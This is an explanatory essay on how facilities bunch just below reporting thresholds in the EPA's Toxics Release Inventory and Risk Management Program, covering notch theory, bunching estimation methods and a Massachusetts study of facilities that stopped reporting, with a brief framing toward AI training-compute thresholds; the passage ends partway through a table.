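# Bunching just below reporting thresholds in toxic release and chemical risk programs, and what it predicts for AI compute thresholds

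## The two chemical programs and their reporting thresholds

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs two programs for facilities that handle dangerous chemicals, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) and the Risk Management Program (RMP). Under the TRI, facilities tell the public each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Under the RMP, facilities plan against accidents with substances that could poison or burn people living nearby. Each program has a reporting threshold, and a facility that exceeds this quantity even slightly takes on all of the program's legal duties, while a facility below it has none.

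A manager near the threshold therefore has a reason to stay below it. If enough managers do, there will be more facilities just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain, which economists call bunching. AI developers could respond in the same way, because laws in the European Union, California and New York attach duties to AI models, or to their developers, above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The chemical programs have had similar thresholds for decades, so they offer some evidence of how firms behave near one. However, facilities below a chemical threshold mostly file nothing, so researchers seldom see bunching directly and often have to infer it.

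### Origins

Both programs go back to the night of December 2–3, 1984, when a tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released tons of methyl isocyanate gas over the city and killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to the hospital, which made it harder for Americans to dismiss Bhopal as a foreign problem. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. Section 313 of the act created the TRI, and the regulation that implements it, eCFR's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting*, dates from February 1988. Section 313 relies on disclosure and sets no limit on what a plant may emit.

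Congress then addressed accident prevention in section 112(r) of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which the RMP rule implements. EPA adopted its list of regulated substances in 1994 and the prevention rules in 1996, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

### The TRI test

A facility must report if it meets all the criteria in EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, which concern its industry, workforce and chemicals. Its main business must fall under a covered code in the government's industrial classification. The covered codes include manufacturing and some other sectors, such as power generation and parts of mining. Federal facilities meet the industry criterion whatever they do.

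The facility must also have at least ten full-time employees or the equivalent, which the flow chart in EPA's *Introduction to TRI for Industry* (2019) gives as 20,000 hours of work a year. Forty people who each work ten hours a week for fifty weeks would reach that total.

For each listed chemical, the facility then adds up three separate totals for the calendar year: the amount manufactured (including imports), the amount processed, and the amount "otherwise used". Processing a chemical means putting it into a product that leaves the plant. "Otherwise used" covers most other uses, such as cleaning parts with solvent or disinfecting water with chlorine. Ecesis' *TRI Reporting*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives the usual thresholds as more than 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or more than 10,000 pounds otherwise used. Because the totals are separate, a plant that processes 24,000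 pounds of toluene and cleans its tanks with another 9,000 handles 33,000 pounds but does not have to report the toluene.

Reporting thresholds are far lower for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The regulation's table, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Lower thresholds for chemicals of special concern*, sets the threshold at 10 pounds for polychlorinated biphenyls and the old insecticide toxaphene, and at 100 pounds for the weedkiller trifluralin. The threshold for dioxins is a tenth of a gram. PFAS, or "forever chemicals," have a 100-pound threshold, and the number listed keeps growing. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* counts 206 after an addition in February 2026, with the first reports on the added chemical due in July 2027. EPA has also changed some of the thresholds for older chemicals,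 which gives researchers a way to study those thresholds.

Whether a facility must file depends on how much of a listed chemical it makes or uses, but the report covers how much of the chemical escapes or becomes waste. A plant that builds 30,000 pounds of a listed chemical into its products must file even if it loses almost none of it. A workshop that uses 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets it all evaporate is below the threshold, so its neighbors will find no entry for it in the inventory. Cutting emissions therefore does not take a facility out of the program. A manager who wants to stay out of the inventory has to practice threshold avoidance, either by cutting the quantity used or by changing how the plant counts it.

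One exception reduces this mismatch. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternate threshold and certification* (2022) lets a facility apply a threshold of 1 million pounds instead if its "annual reportable amount" of a chemical (roughly, everything it released or managed as waste) is 500 pounds or less. The facility then files a short certification, Form A, in place of the full Form R. The low-loss plant above would probably qualify, but most of the persistent chemicals are not eligible for this exception.

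### The RMP test

The RMP test is based on how much of a regulated substance is in one process at one time. It has no minimum workforce and applies across industries, with a few exemptions such as ammonia that farmers hold as fertilizer. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes the covered facilities as those that have such substances "in a process over threshold quantities". EPA lists 140 toxic or flammable substances, with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, the undiluted form common in industrial refrigeration.

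Connected vessels count as one "process", and so do separate vessels close enough together that a single accident could involve both. Two tanks holding 2,000 pounds of chlorine each are over the threshold if they are side by side, but may be under it if they are at opposite ends of a large site. The list includes ammonia dissolved in water only at concentrations of 20 percent or more, so a 19 percent solution does not count toward the threshold. A facility can therefore drop below an RMP threshold by moving a tank or diluting a chemical, without changing what it makes.

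### A flow and a stock

The TRI threshold applies to a flow, the pounds of a chemical that pass through a plant over a year, while the RMP threshold applies to a stock, the most pounds present at any one time. The two amounts can be far apart at the same plant.

A hypothetical frozen-vegetable factory has sixty full-time employees. It uses 12,000 pounds of chlorine a year to disinfect wash water, and always has 500 pounds left when the next delivery arrives. With *n* equal deliveries a year, the most chlorine it holds at once is 500 + 12,000/*n* pounds. The factory also keeps 14,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia circulating in its refrigeration system and adds 800 pounds a year to replace leaks. For a chemical that circulates in a closed loop, the TRI counts only what the plant adds during the year, including the first filling in the year it happens.

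| Chemical and delivery schedule | Used in the year (lb) | Most held at once (lb) | TRI | RMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, monthly | 12,000 | 1,500 | Yes | No |
| Chlorine, every two months | 12,000 | 2,500 | Yes | No |
| Chlorine, quarterly | 12,000 | 3,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Ammonia, closed loop | 800 | 14,000 | No | Yes |

If the factory used only chlorine and took monthly deliveries, it would report to the TRI but have no RMP duties. If it used only ammonia, it would have RMP duties but would not report to the TRI.

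The chlorine rows also show that a manager would have to avoid the two thresholds in different ways. Changing the delivery schedule doesn't affect the TRI result, because the factory still uses 12,000 pounds a year. To avoid TRI reporting, it would have to use at least 2,000 pounds less. The RMP result depends entirely on the schedule. With six deliveries a year, the factory holds exactly 2,500 pounds at its peak, and the rule doesn't apply because it covers only factories that hold *more* than that. If a researcher found many such factories at 2,400 or 2,500 pounds and few at 2,600, that would be bunching. It is harder to say whether the town is safer, since storing less chlorine also means more trucks and more hose connections.

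### What a facility pays for crossing

The direct burden of TRI reporting is paperwork. A facility files a separate form for each chemical over its reporting threshold, and the first form probably takes the most work because somebody has to learn the system. Lion Technology's *TRI Reports Due July 1* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for failing to file as $71,545 per violation per day. A plant near the threshold therefore has reason to get clearly below it, or at least to have a defensible calculation showing that it did. The plant does this calculation itself, usually from purchase and production records.

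Publicity may matter more to firms than paperwork. EPA publishes the reports for each facility and lists uses for the data such as comparing a plant with similar plants across the country, setting priorities for pollution work in an area, and supporting regulation. A firm that crosses the threshold gives this information to its neighbors, journalists and its regulator. The harm varies by firm, and a household brand with a plant in a suburb has more to lose than a little-known supplier.

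The RMP requires more work. A covered facility estimates how far a worst-case release would reach, records its accidents over the past five years, coordinates with local emergency responders and, in most cases, runs a prevention program. It reports the results in a risk management plan, which it must revise and resubmit every five years, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. Inspectors may also visit. EPA sorts processes into three levels, from Program 1, for those whose worst-case release would not reach the public, to Program 3, which has the strictest requirements. Even before the latest amendments, facilities with Program 2 or 3 processes had to audit their own compliance at least every three years and investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023). A facility below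 the threshold still has a general legal duty to manage its chemicals safely, but it does not have to submit a plan.

The size of this second jump in a few years is uncertain because administrations keep rewriting the rule. EPA added duties in 2017, withdrew many of them in 2019, and restored and extended them in March 2024. The 2024 requirements include root-cause analysis and outside audits after accidents, and a study of safer technologies at refineries and chemical plants. Most of these duties start on May 10, 2027, and the matching changes to the plans are due a year later. On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed to withdraw or cut back much of this, in what Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* calls a "near-complete reversal". The agency took comments until May 11, and its page still listed the change as a proposal in August. In *EPA Proposes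 Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), also from August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. The main changes affect what a covered facility must do, and therefore the burden of crossing a threshold, but not the threshold quantities themselves.

EPA's 2023 draft analysis, which went to White House reviewers before the 2024 rule was final, estimated that the new duties would cost $256.9 million a year, at a 3 percent discount rate, for 11,740 facilities with current plans. That averages nearly $22,000 per facility, but about $214 million of the total comes from safer-technology studies and the equipment changes that follow from them, which fall on petroleum and chemical manufacturers. The other new duties cost about $3,600 per facility, on top of the cost of the older duties. Most of the plants facing the highest costs could not get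 under a threshold if they tried, since a refinery, for example, cannot operate with only 2,500 pounds of a chemical. The facilities with a real choice are more likely to be water works, cold stores and small users of chlorine or ammonia, for which the new costs are modest. The rule's large total cost is therefore weak evidence that many facilities will reduce their stocks to avoid it.

### What the federal records leave out

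A researcher needs data on quantities both above and below the threshold to see bunching directly. Suppose that without a 2,500-pound threshold, forty plants would hold between 2,400 and 2,500 pounds of chlorine, and another forty between 2,500 and 2,600. If the threshold leads fifteen plants in the second group to cut their stocks to just under 2,500 pounds, the data will show fifty-five plants just below the threshold and twenty-five just above it.

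The RMP files would contain only the twenty-five plants above the threshold. A plan states how much of each substance a covered process holds, so a researcher can study the distribution above the threshold but has no data below it, a limitation statisticians call truncation. The researcher may notice that twenty-five is low compared with the groups further up, but couldn't tell from the files whether fifteen plants had trimmed their stocks, fifteen had switched to another disinfectant, or the distribution had always been thin at that point.

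The TRI is worse for this purpose because it does not collect the quantity that decides coverage, which is how many pounds of a chemical a plant manufactured, processed or used. Only facilities above the threshold file Form R, which covers releases, waste and, in broad bands, the largest amount on site during the year. The federal inventory alone therefore cannot show even a shortage of facilities just above 25,000 pounds.

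The TRI shows when a facility reported one year and stopped the next. The facility's use may have fallen from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, or to zero. It may have closed, dropped below ten employees, or failed to comply. Facilities can tell EPA why they stopped, but the agency's reporting instructions, under *Optional Facility-Level Information and Non-Reporting*, don't require them to.

Truncation also affects accident counts. In support of its 2026 proposal, EPA cites a fall in RMP-reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as Holland & Knight report, and treats it as a sign that the older rules were working. They may well have been, but only covered facilities report these accidents. If a plant cuts its chlorine from 2,600 pounds to 2,400, any later leak there is not counted, even though the plant has nearly as much chlorine to spill.

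## What economic theory predicts at a threshold

Economists call a threshold a notch when going one unit over it brings the full burden of a rule. Most of the theory comes from research on taxes. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) describes a tax notch as a jump in what somebody owes caused by a small change in behavior. The TRI and RMP thresholds work the same way, except that crossing them brings paperwork, publicity and safety duties instead of a tax.

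### One facility's choice

Let *T* be the reporting threshold and *q\** the number of pounds a facility would use in a year if there were no threshold. If *q\** is above *T*, the manager can pay the fixed cost *F* of being in the program, or cut use to *T* and lose

(*k*/2)(*q\** − *T*)²

where *k* measures how hard it is for the plant to do without the chemical. The loss grows with the square of the cut because a sensible manager starts with the pounds the plant needs least, such as solvent that evaporates from an open tank. Each further pound is harder to save than the one before. Cutting is cheaper than paying *F* as long as

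*q\** < *T* + √(2*F*/*k*)

In an invented example, the threshold is 10,000 pounds, *F* = $5,000 and *k* = $0.002 per square pound. A facility that would otherwise use 10,100 pounds loses $10 by cutting to the threshold and avoids the $5,000 cost. One that would use 12,000 pounds loses $4,000, so it also cuts. At 13,000 pounds the loss would be $9,000, so the facility stays above the threshold and files. Facilities cut if they would otherwise use between 10,000 pounds and 10,000 + √5,000,000, or about 12,236 pounds.

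Because of the square root, the response grows more slowly than *F*. If *F* rises fourfold to $20,000, the range of facilities that cut only doubles, from 2,236 pounds wide to 4,472. *F* may be much lower for a plant that already reports another chemical, and at $1,250 the range shrinks to 1,118 pounds. The value of *k* varies at least as much. A cold store that can only run on ammonia has a very high *k* and will hardly respond.

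### From one facility to a distribution

Suppose that the counterfactual distribution, the spread of quantities without a threshold, has 40 facilities in every 1,000-pound range. About 89 facilities (40 × 2.236) then fall between the threshold and the cutoff, and all 89 move to 10,000 pounds or just below. The fourth column of the table gives the numbers if half of these facilities do nothing instead, perhaps because their managers don't know the rule or don't have time to change the process.

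| Pounds used in the year | No threshold | Everyone responds | Half respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,001–9,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 9,001–10,000 | 40 | 129 | 85 |
| 10,001–11,000 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 11,001–12,000 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 12,001–13,000 | 40 | 31 | 35 |
| 13,001–14,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The surplus just below the threshold is called the excess mass, and the shortage above it is called the missing mass. Each is 89 if everyone responds and about 45 if half do.

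Frictions are obstacles that keep people from responding, and tax data show that they can be large. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012) used tax records from Pakistan, where crossing an income cutoff raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income added 12,500 rupees to a self-employed person's tax. Somebody who earned 505,000 could have worked less and kept more by earning 500,000, so no ordinary preference explains why anyone would stay at 505,000. Yet about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in such ranges stayed. Kleven and Waseem could therefore estimate the response without frictions by dividing the excess mass by the share of people who had moved. In the table, dividing 45 by one half gives the original 89, apart from rounding.

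This correction is harder to make for chemicals. Income and tax are both in rupees, so the tax schedule alone shows which incomes a taxpayer would be better off leaving. What a plant loses by using 500 fewer pounds depends on *k*, which researchers don't observe, so they can't tell whether a facility at 10,500 pounds has an inattentive manager or needs every pound.

Uncertainty about the year's total also makes bunching less sharp. If a plant's use varies around its plan with a standard deviation of 500 pounds, a manager who plans for exactly 10,000 has an even chance of going over. Planning for 9,000 lowers that chance to about 2 percent but requires a larger cut in use. Cautious managers would then produce a hump somewhere between 8,000 and 10,000 pounds, with no spike at the threshold. Errors in the records also flatten the spike, and they make some facilities appear to be in the gap when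 they aren't. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) therefore add random noise to the notch model that they fit to air pollution permits in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*.

### Estimating the counterfactual

Researchers see only the distribution with the threshold in place, so they have to estimate the one that would exist without it. Emmanuel Saez developed an early version of this estimation method in 2010 for kinks, points where a tax rate changes but the total tax doesn't jump. Kleven and Waseem extended it to notches in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013).

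The researcher sorts the data into narrow bins, sets aside those near the threshold, and fits a smooth curve through the rest. In the notation of the Pakistani study, the regression is

*c*ⱼ = Σᵢ βᵢ(*z*ⱼ)ⁱ + Σᵣ γᵣ·1[*z*ⱼ = *r*] + νⱼ

where *c*ⱼ is the number of cases in bin *j* and *z*ⱼ is the income (or here, the pounds) at that bin. The first sum is a polynomial, which is the smooth curve. The second gives each bin near the threshold a term of its own, so that those bins have no influence on the curve, and νⱼ is an error term. The curve without the second sum is the estimated counterfactual. Adding up the differences between the actual counts and the curve gives the excess mass below the threshold and the missing mass above it.

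The result depends on how many bins the researcher sets aside. The lower end of the range is usually obvious from a graph, because people who respond to a notch tend to land close to it. The upper end is harder to see, because they come from a wide range above the notch. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, which contains a later version of the Pakistani study, starts with a narrow range and widens it until the missing mass equals the excess mass, on the reasoning that the extra people below the notch must have come from above it. If everyone responds in the invented example, ending the range at 11,000 pounds would give a missing mass of at most 40, compared with an excess mass of 89. The two are equal when the range ends at about 12,236 pounds.

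Bunching can occur without a visible gap above the threshold. If the counterfactual distribution falls steeply, as it would where small users greatly outnumber large ones, the actual distribution may also fall throughout the affected range, and only a comparison with the fitted curve will show that anything is missing.

Kleven and Waseem could observe bunching in the Pakistani data because people on both sides of each cutoff filed returns. Facilities below the RMP threshold don't have to file, so a researcher using the RMP files would have to extend the curve down to the threshold from the facilities above it, with no observed excess mass to check it against.

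### The dispute over the smooth curve

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, raised the main objection to the method. The excess mass depends both on how strongly people respond to the threshold and on how many would have been near it anyway. The excess mass alone can't separate the two, because the data don't show where the people who moved would otherwise have been.

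In the invented example, an excess mass of 89 could come from 40 facilities per 1,000 pounds and a range of 2,236 pounds, which implies that entering the program costs $5,000. It could also come from 80 facilities per 1,000 pounds and a range half as wide, which implies a cost of $1,250, or from 20 per 1,000 pounds and a range twice as wide, which implies a cost of $20,000. The same cluster is consistent with all three costs if nothing limits the shape of the counterfactual.

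The objection is mainly about the size of the response. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) explains that bunching is still compelling evidence of some response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. This is a considerable concession for the chemical programs, where the more basic question is whether facilities respond at all.

In principle, researchers can also learn more from a notch than from a kink. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, prove that in the standard tax model a notch can reveal the strength of the response, because it leaves an empty interval whose width depends on that strength. Blomquist and colleagues accept the logic but point out that such gaps don't appear in real data. The Pakistani records support this, since many taxpayers remained in the interval even where staying made no sense.

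A more practical reply is to limit how far the counterfactual can depart from a plausible shape, and to report a range of answers. If we can safely assume between 30 and 50 facilities per 1,000 pounds above the invented threshold, the implied cost of entering the program is between $3,200 and about $8,900. Bertanha and colleagues similarly limit how steeply the underlying distribution can slope in their study of a US tax credit for low earners. For married self-employed people, they find an elasticity (roughly, the percentage change in reported income for a one percent change in the tax incentive) of at least 0.48, while the older straight-line method gives 0.77. In a standard model, the best top tax rate is 48 percent if the elasticity is 0.48 and 37 percent if it is 0.77. The choice of method made little difference for unmarried self-employed people. Bertanha and colleagues recommend that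 researchers routinely run all the methods and check whether the estimates agree.

The most convincing reply is probably to check the curve against a real distribution without the threshold, either from before a reform or from another place.

 

Waseem does this with Pakistani companies, which paid either a tax on profits or a tax on turnover, whichever was larger. For most of them the two were equal when profits were 1.43 percent of turnover, and companies clustered sharply at that point. In 2008 the government dropped the turnover tax and the cluster disappeared. In 2010 it brought the tax back at twice the old rate, which moved the crossing point to 2.86 percent, and the cluster moved there. It is hard to think of anything else about company profits that would produce this pattern. This threshold was a kink, but the same test works for a notch.

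A cluster that remains at the old threshold after a reform is only weak evidence that the threshold didn't cause it. *Bunching and Adjustment Costs*, a study of tax reforms in Cyprus that created kinks and later removed them, finds that frictions slowed both the bunching and its disappearance. Similarly, a plant that has paid for equipment to use less solvent probably won't remove it when a threshold moves.

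### Clusters with other causes

The smoothness assumption fails most obviously at round numbers. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed taxpayers in the Pakistani study reported their income in whole thousands, and the tax cutoffs were round numbers too. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analyzed the taxpayers who didn't round. For the full group, they compared cutoffs with similarly round numbers where the tax didn't change. This comparison excluded the lowest cutoffs, because the roundest numbers in that range were all cutoffs. Chemical thresholds of 2,500, 10,000 and 25,000 pounds have the same problem, because few nearby numbers are as round.

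People sometimes choose round amounts, rather than just rounding when they fill in forms. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, find clusters in administrative wage records, where employers had actually paid the round amounts. The wages missing from the distribution were spread evenly on both sides of the round number. That suggests a test for chemicals, because a notch at 10,000 pounds attracts facilities only from above. A shortage of facilities at 9,800 pounds as well as at 10,200 would point to rounding.

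A threshold can also attract people for reasons other than cost. Seibold (2021), in *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior*, studied 644 discontinuities in German pension benefits and found that financial incentives alone couldn't explain why so many people retired at the statutory ages. He argues that they treat those ages as reference points. If managers likewise come to see 10,000 pounds as the normal limit for a well-run plant, the threshold still causes the bunching, but a researcher who infers *F* from it will overestimate *F*.

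Standard container sizes alone could produce a cluster just below a threshold. If a supplier sells a chemical only in 2,000-pound containers, plants will hold about 2,000 or 4,000 pounds, and almost none will hold 2,600. If the threshold is 2,500 pounds, this pattern looks just like avoidance. To distinguish the two, a researcher can look for similar clusters at 4,000 and 6,000 pounds, or check whether plants that bought the same containers before the threshold existed also clustered at 2,000.

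When the data show only that a facility stopped reporting, ordinary decline is hard to distinguish from avoidance. A plant that uses 13,000 pounds and shrinks by 10 percent a year will use 11,700, then 10,530, then 9,477. It falls below the 10,000-pound threshold in the third year, though the manager may never have thought about the threshold. Sometimes a document shows the reason. Ozaltun and colleagues cite an ExxonMobil permit in Baton Rouge that the company amended in 2019 to remove equipment it had already shut down. Otherwise, the best evidence is the quantities in later years, because a declining plant keeps using less, while a plant that is avoiding the threshold has reason to stop just below it. Declining plants should also cross 11,000 or 9,000 pounds about as often as they cross 10,000, after adjusting for how many start near each level.

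### Four ways to get below

Even when a threshold causes bunching, the cluster doesn't show what the facilities changed. It doesn't show, for example, how a plant that would have used 11,000 pounds of solvent for cleaning came to record 9,900.

The plant may really have used less, for example by recovering and reusing solvent. Its purchases would then fall relative to its output.

The plant may instead have relabelled the activity. Because the TRI totals are separate, moving 1,100 pounds from "otherwise used" to "processed" would put the plant under both thresholds. A company could also split the work between two sites. Taxpayers relabel income in much the same way. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half of their income came from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below that share and fewer than expected above it.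 To detect relabelling, a researcher has to add up all the categories across all the sites with the same owner. If the total is still 11,000 pounds, the company has not reduced its use of the chemical.

A third possibility is that the plant replaced some of the solvent with another chemical, which may be safer or may simply not be on the list. Purchase records for the other chemical would show this. Complete replacement leaves a different pattern in the distribution, because the plant drops to zero instead of joining the cluster just below the threshold. In the invented example, a plant that would otherwise use 20,000 pounds would lose $100,000 by cutting to 10,000, so it would rather pay the $5,000 cost of the program. But if it can switch completely to a substitute for $3,000, it will do that instead. The missing mass above the threshold would then exceed the excess mass just below it,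 and a method that assumes the two are equal would give wrong estimates.

Finally, the plant may still use 11,000 pounds and misreport it. The best evidence on misreporting comes from records kept by others. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that Pakistani wage earners declared with what their employers had reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. Waseem found that much less of the response was real among companies. Switching between the profit and turnover taxes hardly changed a company's incentive to produce, but it greatly changed the reward for inventing costs. Real changes alone could explain the clusters only if output responded to taxes with an elasticity of 15 to 133, which is unrealistically high. Clustering was also stronger among small companies and retailers, whose sales leave fewer records with others.

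For a chemical plant, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report is the supplier's delivery records. A researcher with these records could compare deliveries with the quantity the plant claims to have used.

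## Facilities that stopped reporting in Massachusetts

When a chemical disappears from a plant's federal report, the public can't tell whether the plant stopped using it or just used a little less. Massachusetts collects information that helps distinguish the two. Under the state's 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA), facilities report how many pounds of each chemical they use as well as how many they release. A facility that stops reporting a chemical can also tell the state why.

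Lori Snyder, then at Harvard, used this information to study the years 1990 to 1999. Her paper appeared in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). She later published the work as a journal article, *What do we really know?* (2008), under the name Lori Bennear. Her evidence on bunching is indirect because she could tell that many facilities had fallen below the threshold while still using the chemical, but not how far below it they were.

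### What Massachusetts facilities report

Facilities send the state both the federal form on releases and a form on their use of each chemical, according to the *Toxics Use Reduction Reporting Instructions* (2025) from MassDEP, the state's environmental agency. The state's list of chemicals is longer than the federal one because it includes substances listed under Superfund, the federal law on hazardous waste sites. The basic thresholds are the same as in the TRI, but the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9A* now also sets a threshold of 1,000 pounds for "higher hazard" substances.

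The rules of the 1990s, as Snyder describes them, were stricter than the TRI in another way. A facility that exceeded a federal threshold for any one chemical had to report every listed chemical whose manufactured, processed and otherwise used amounts totalled more than 10,000 pounds. A plant that processes 24,000 pounds of toluene and cleans its tanks with another 9,000 is under the TRI thresholds, but Massachusetts would have required it to report the toluene if it exceeded a federal threshold for another chemical. Relabelling some of the cleaning solvent as processed would not have helped, because both amounts counted toward the same total.

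A manager near the threshold also has more to gain from staying below it in Massachusetts than under the TRI alone. A covered facility must pay a toxics use fee and plan every other year how it could use less of these chemicals. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Higher and Lower Hazard Substances* explains that part of the fee is charged per chemical, except for substances in the lower hazard class.

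The use data are still truncated. A facility files a use form for a chemical only if the amount it uses is above the threshold, so if it cuts its use from 10,600 pounds to 9,800, the state receives the first number but not the second.

### The reasons facilities gave

In all, 1,092 facilities filed 23,200 chemical reports from 1990 to 1999. Snyder found 3,758 cases in which a facility reported a chemical one year but not the next. Each case is one chemical at one facility, so a plant that stops reporting three chemicals counts three times. In 379 cases, the facility reported the chemical again in a later year.

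The state's form has an optional multiple-choice question about why a facility no longer reports a chemical. Facilities answered it in 1,271 cases, about a third of the total.

| Reason for no longer reporting | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use below the threshold but above zero | 844 | 66.4% |
| Chemical not used this year | 96 | 7.6% |
| Replaced with a different chemical | 87 | 6.8% |
| Use eliminated without a substitute | 60 | 4.7% |
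| Decline in business | 31 | 2.4% |
| Other | 153 | 12.0% |

The most common explanation for an "other" answer was that the state had taken the chemical off its list.

Two-thirds of the answers thus describe a chemical that the plant still used but no longer had to report. This is strong evidence that plants often keep using a chemical after they stop reporting it. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because the answer choices overlap. "Use below the threshold" describes a result and "decline in business" describes a cause, so a plant that used less solvent because it had fewer orders could truthfully give either answer. A plant that recycled solvent to save money would also give the same answer as one that recycled it to avoid reporting.

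The state's goals may also have influenced the answers. Tom Beierle of Resources for the Future, a research institute, raised this point as a discussant at the workshop. Massachusetts was encouraging companies to use fewer toxic chemicals, so a manager might have liked to tell the state that use had fallen.

### Filling in the missing answers

To estimate how much pollution had dropped out of the records, Snyder also needed a reason for the roughly 2,500 cases in which the facility didn't answer. She first checked whether the facilities that answered resembled the others. Releases in the last year of reporting averaged 16,749 pounds for those that answered and 18,102 for those that didn't. The difference of 1,353 pounds is small compared with its standard error of 4,567. But the two groups differed significantly in 7 of 28 industries and in 4 of the 9 years in which reporting could stop.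 They may also have differed in ways that the records don't show. Snyder couldn't correct for this, so she assumed that the answers were reasonably representative.

She then fitted a logit, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't, to the cases with answers. The outcome was whether the facility had stopped reporting because its use had fallen below the threshold without reaching zero. The model gives the probability of this as

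*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), with *x* = β₀ + β₁(*U* − 10,000) + β₂*R* + industry and year terms

where *U* is the number of pounds of the chemical that the facility used in its last year of reporting and *R* is the number it released. *U* − 10,000 is the facility's distance from the threshold.

Snyder expected a plant's distance from the reporting threshold to matter because of research on company earnings by François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser. Managers with a profit target adjust their earnings most when they are just short of it, since no adjustment will help if they are far away. She reasoned that a plant just above 10,000 pounds similarly has the most to gain from a small cut.

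The estimates are consistent with this. The coefficient on distance is −0.00001, so each additional 10,000 pounds lowers the odds of the "below the threshold" explanation by about a tenth. In her baseline case, the probability of that explanation is 60 percent, and it rises by 6.5 percentage points if the distance is 10 percent shorter than average. Facilities with lower releases were also more likely to have stopped reporting for this reason.

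However, the distance is wrong for some plants. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of one listed chemical and 12,000 of another, and does nothing else with either. It has to report both, because 26,000 pounds is above the federal threshold for processing. If it processed 2,000 pounds less of the first chemical, it wouldn't have to report either. But the model would place the first chemical 16,000 pounds above the threshold.

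Snyder applied the model to the 2,482 cases without an answer and counted a case as "below the threshold" if the predicted probability was over 50 percent. This added 1,786 cases to the 844 that facilities had reported, for a total of 2,630, or 70 percent of the cases in which reporting stopped.

The 50 percent rule probably overstates how many cases were below the threshold. If a hundred cases each have a 60 percent probability of being below it, about sixty of them would be, but the rule counts all hundred. The rule undercounts cases with a probability under 50 percent, such as 40 percent, but there were fewer of those. It put 72 percent of the facilities that did not answer below the threshold, compared with 66 percent of those that did.

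### How much pollution left the records

A facility's reported releases are

*Y*(reported) = Σ *r*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is what it really releases of chemical *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if its use of that chemical is over the threshold and 0 if it isn't. Anyone who adds up the inventory therefore treats unreported releases as zero. In general, a change in the reported total matches the real change only if the facility reports every chemical it uses in both years. Snyder calls the resulting error truncation bias. It is an awkward kind of truncation, because whether a release appears in the data depends on how much of the chemical the plant used, and use is a poor guide to releases. In her data, use, industry, year and type of chemical together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in releases.

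Since nobody recorded the missing releases, she made three estimates. The lower bound assumes that a facility releases none of a chemical after it stops reporting it. The upper bound assumes that a facility that fell below the threshold keeps releasing the amount in its last report indefinitely. The third estimate, a projection between the two, assumes that the unreported releases shrink each year at the average rate for facilities that still report. If a facility stopped reporting for any other reason, such as switching to a substitute, all three estimates put its later releases at zero.

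*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the EPA grant that funded this research, illustrates the estimates with a hypothetical facility. In 1992 the facility reports releasing 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other, because it fell below the reporting threshold for that chemical.

| Assumption about the unreported chemical | Its releases in 1993 (lb) | Facility total (lb) | Change from 1992 |
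|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 | 495 | −50.5% |
| Projection | 475 | 970 | −3.0% |
| Upper bound | 500 | 995 | −0.5% |

The projection multiplies the last reported figure by 0.95 because total releases in one year were, on average, about 95 percent of those in the year before. Snyder's total combines what a plant releases on its own site with what it sends elsewhere, including waste sent for recycling. John Dombrowski of EPA pointed out at the workshop that the agency's own total excludes waste sent for recycling. On-site releases alone averaged 80 percent of the previous year's.

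These assumptions matter more as the years pass. By 1999, the upper bound for the hypothetical facility is still 500 pounds of the unreported chemical. The projection is 349 pounds using the rate for total releases and 105 pounds using the rate for on-site releases.

Snyder defends the upper bound with 287 observations in which a facility fell below the threshold and later started reporting the chemical again. When reporting resumed, releases were on average 796 pounds higher than in the facility's last report before the gap. But as she acknowledges, these facilities resumed reporting because their use of the chemical had grown, so they are weak evidence about facilities that stayed below the threshold.

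For the whole state, she included only chemicals and industries that had been in the program from the start, so that rule changes wouldn't affect the trend. These are her estimates for selected years, in thousands of pounds.

| Releases | Year | Lower bound (as reported) | Projection | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1991 | 43,294 | 45,228 | 45,337 |
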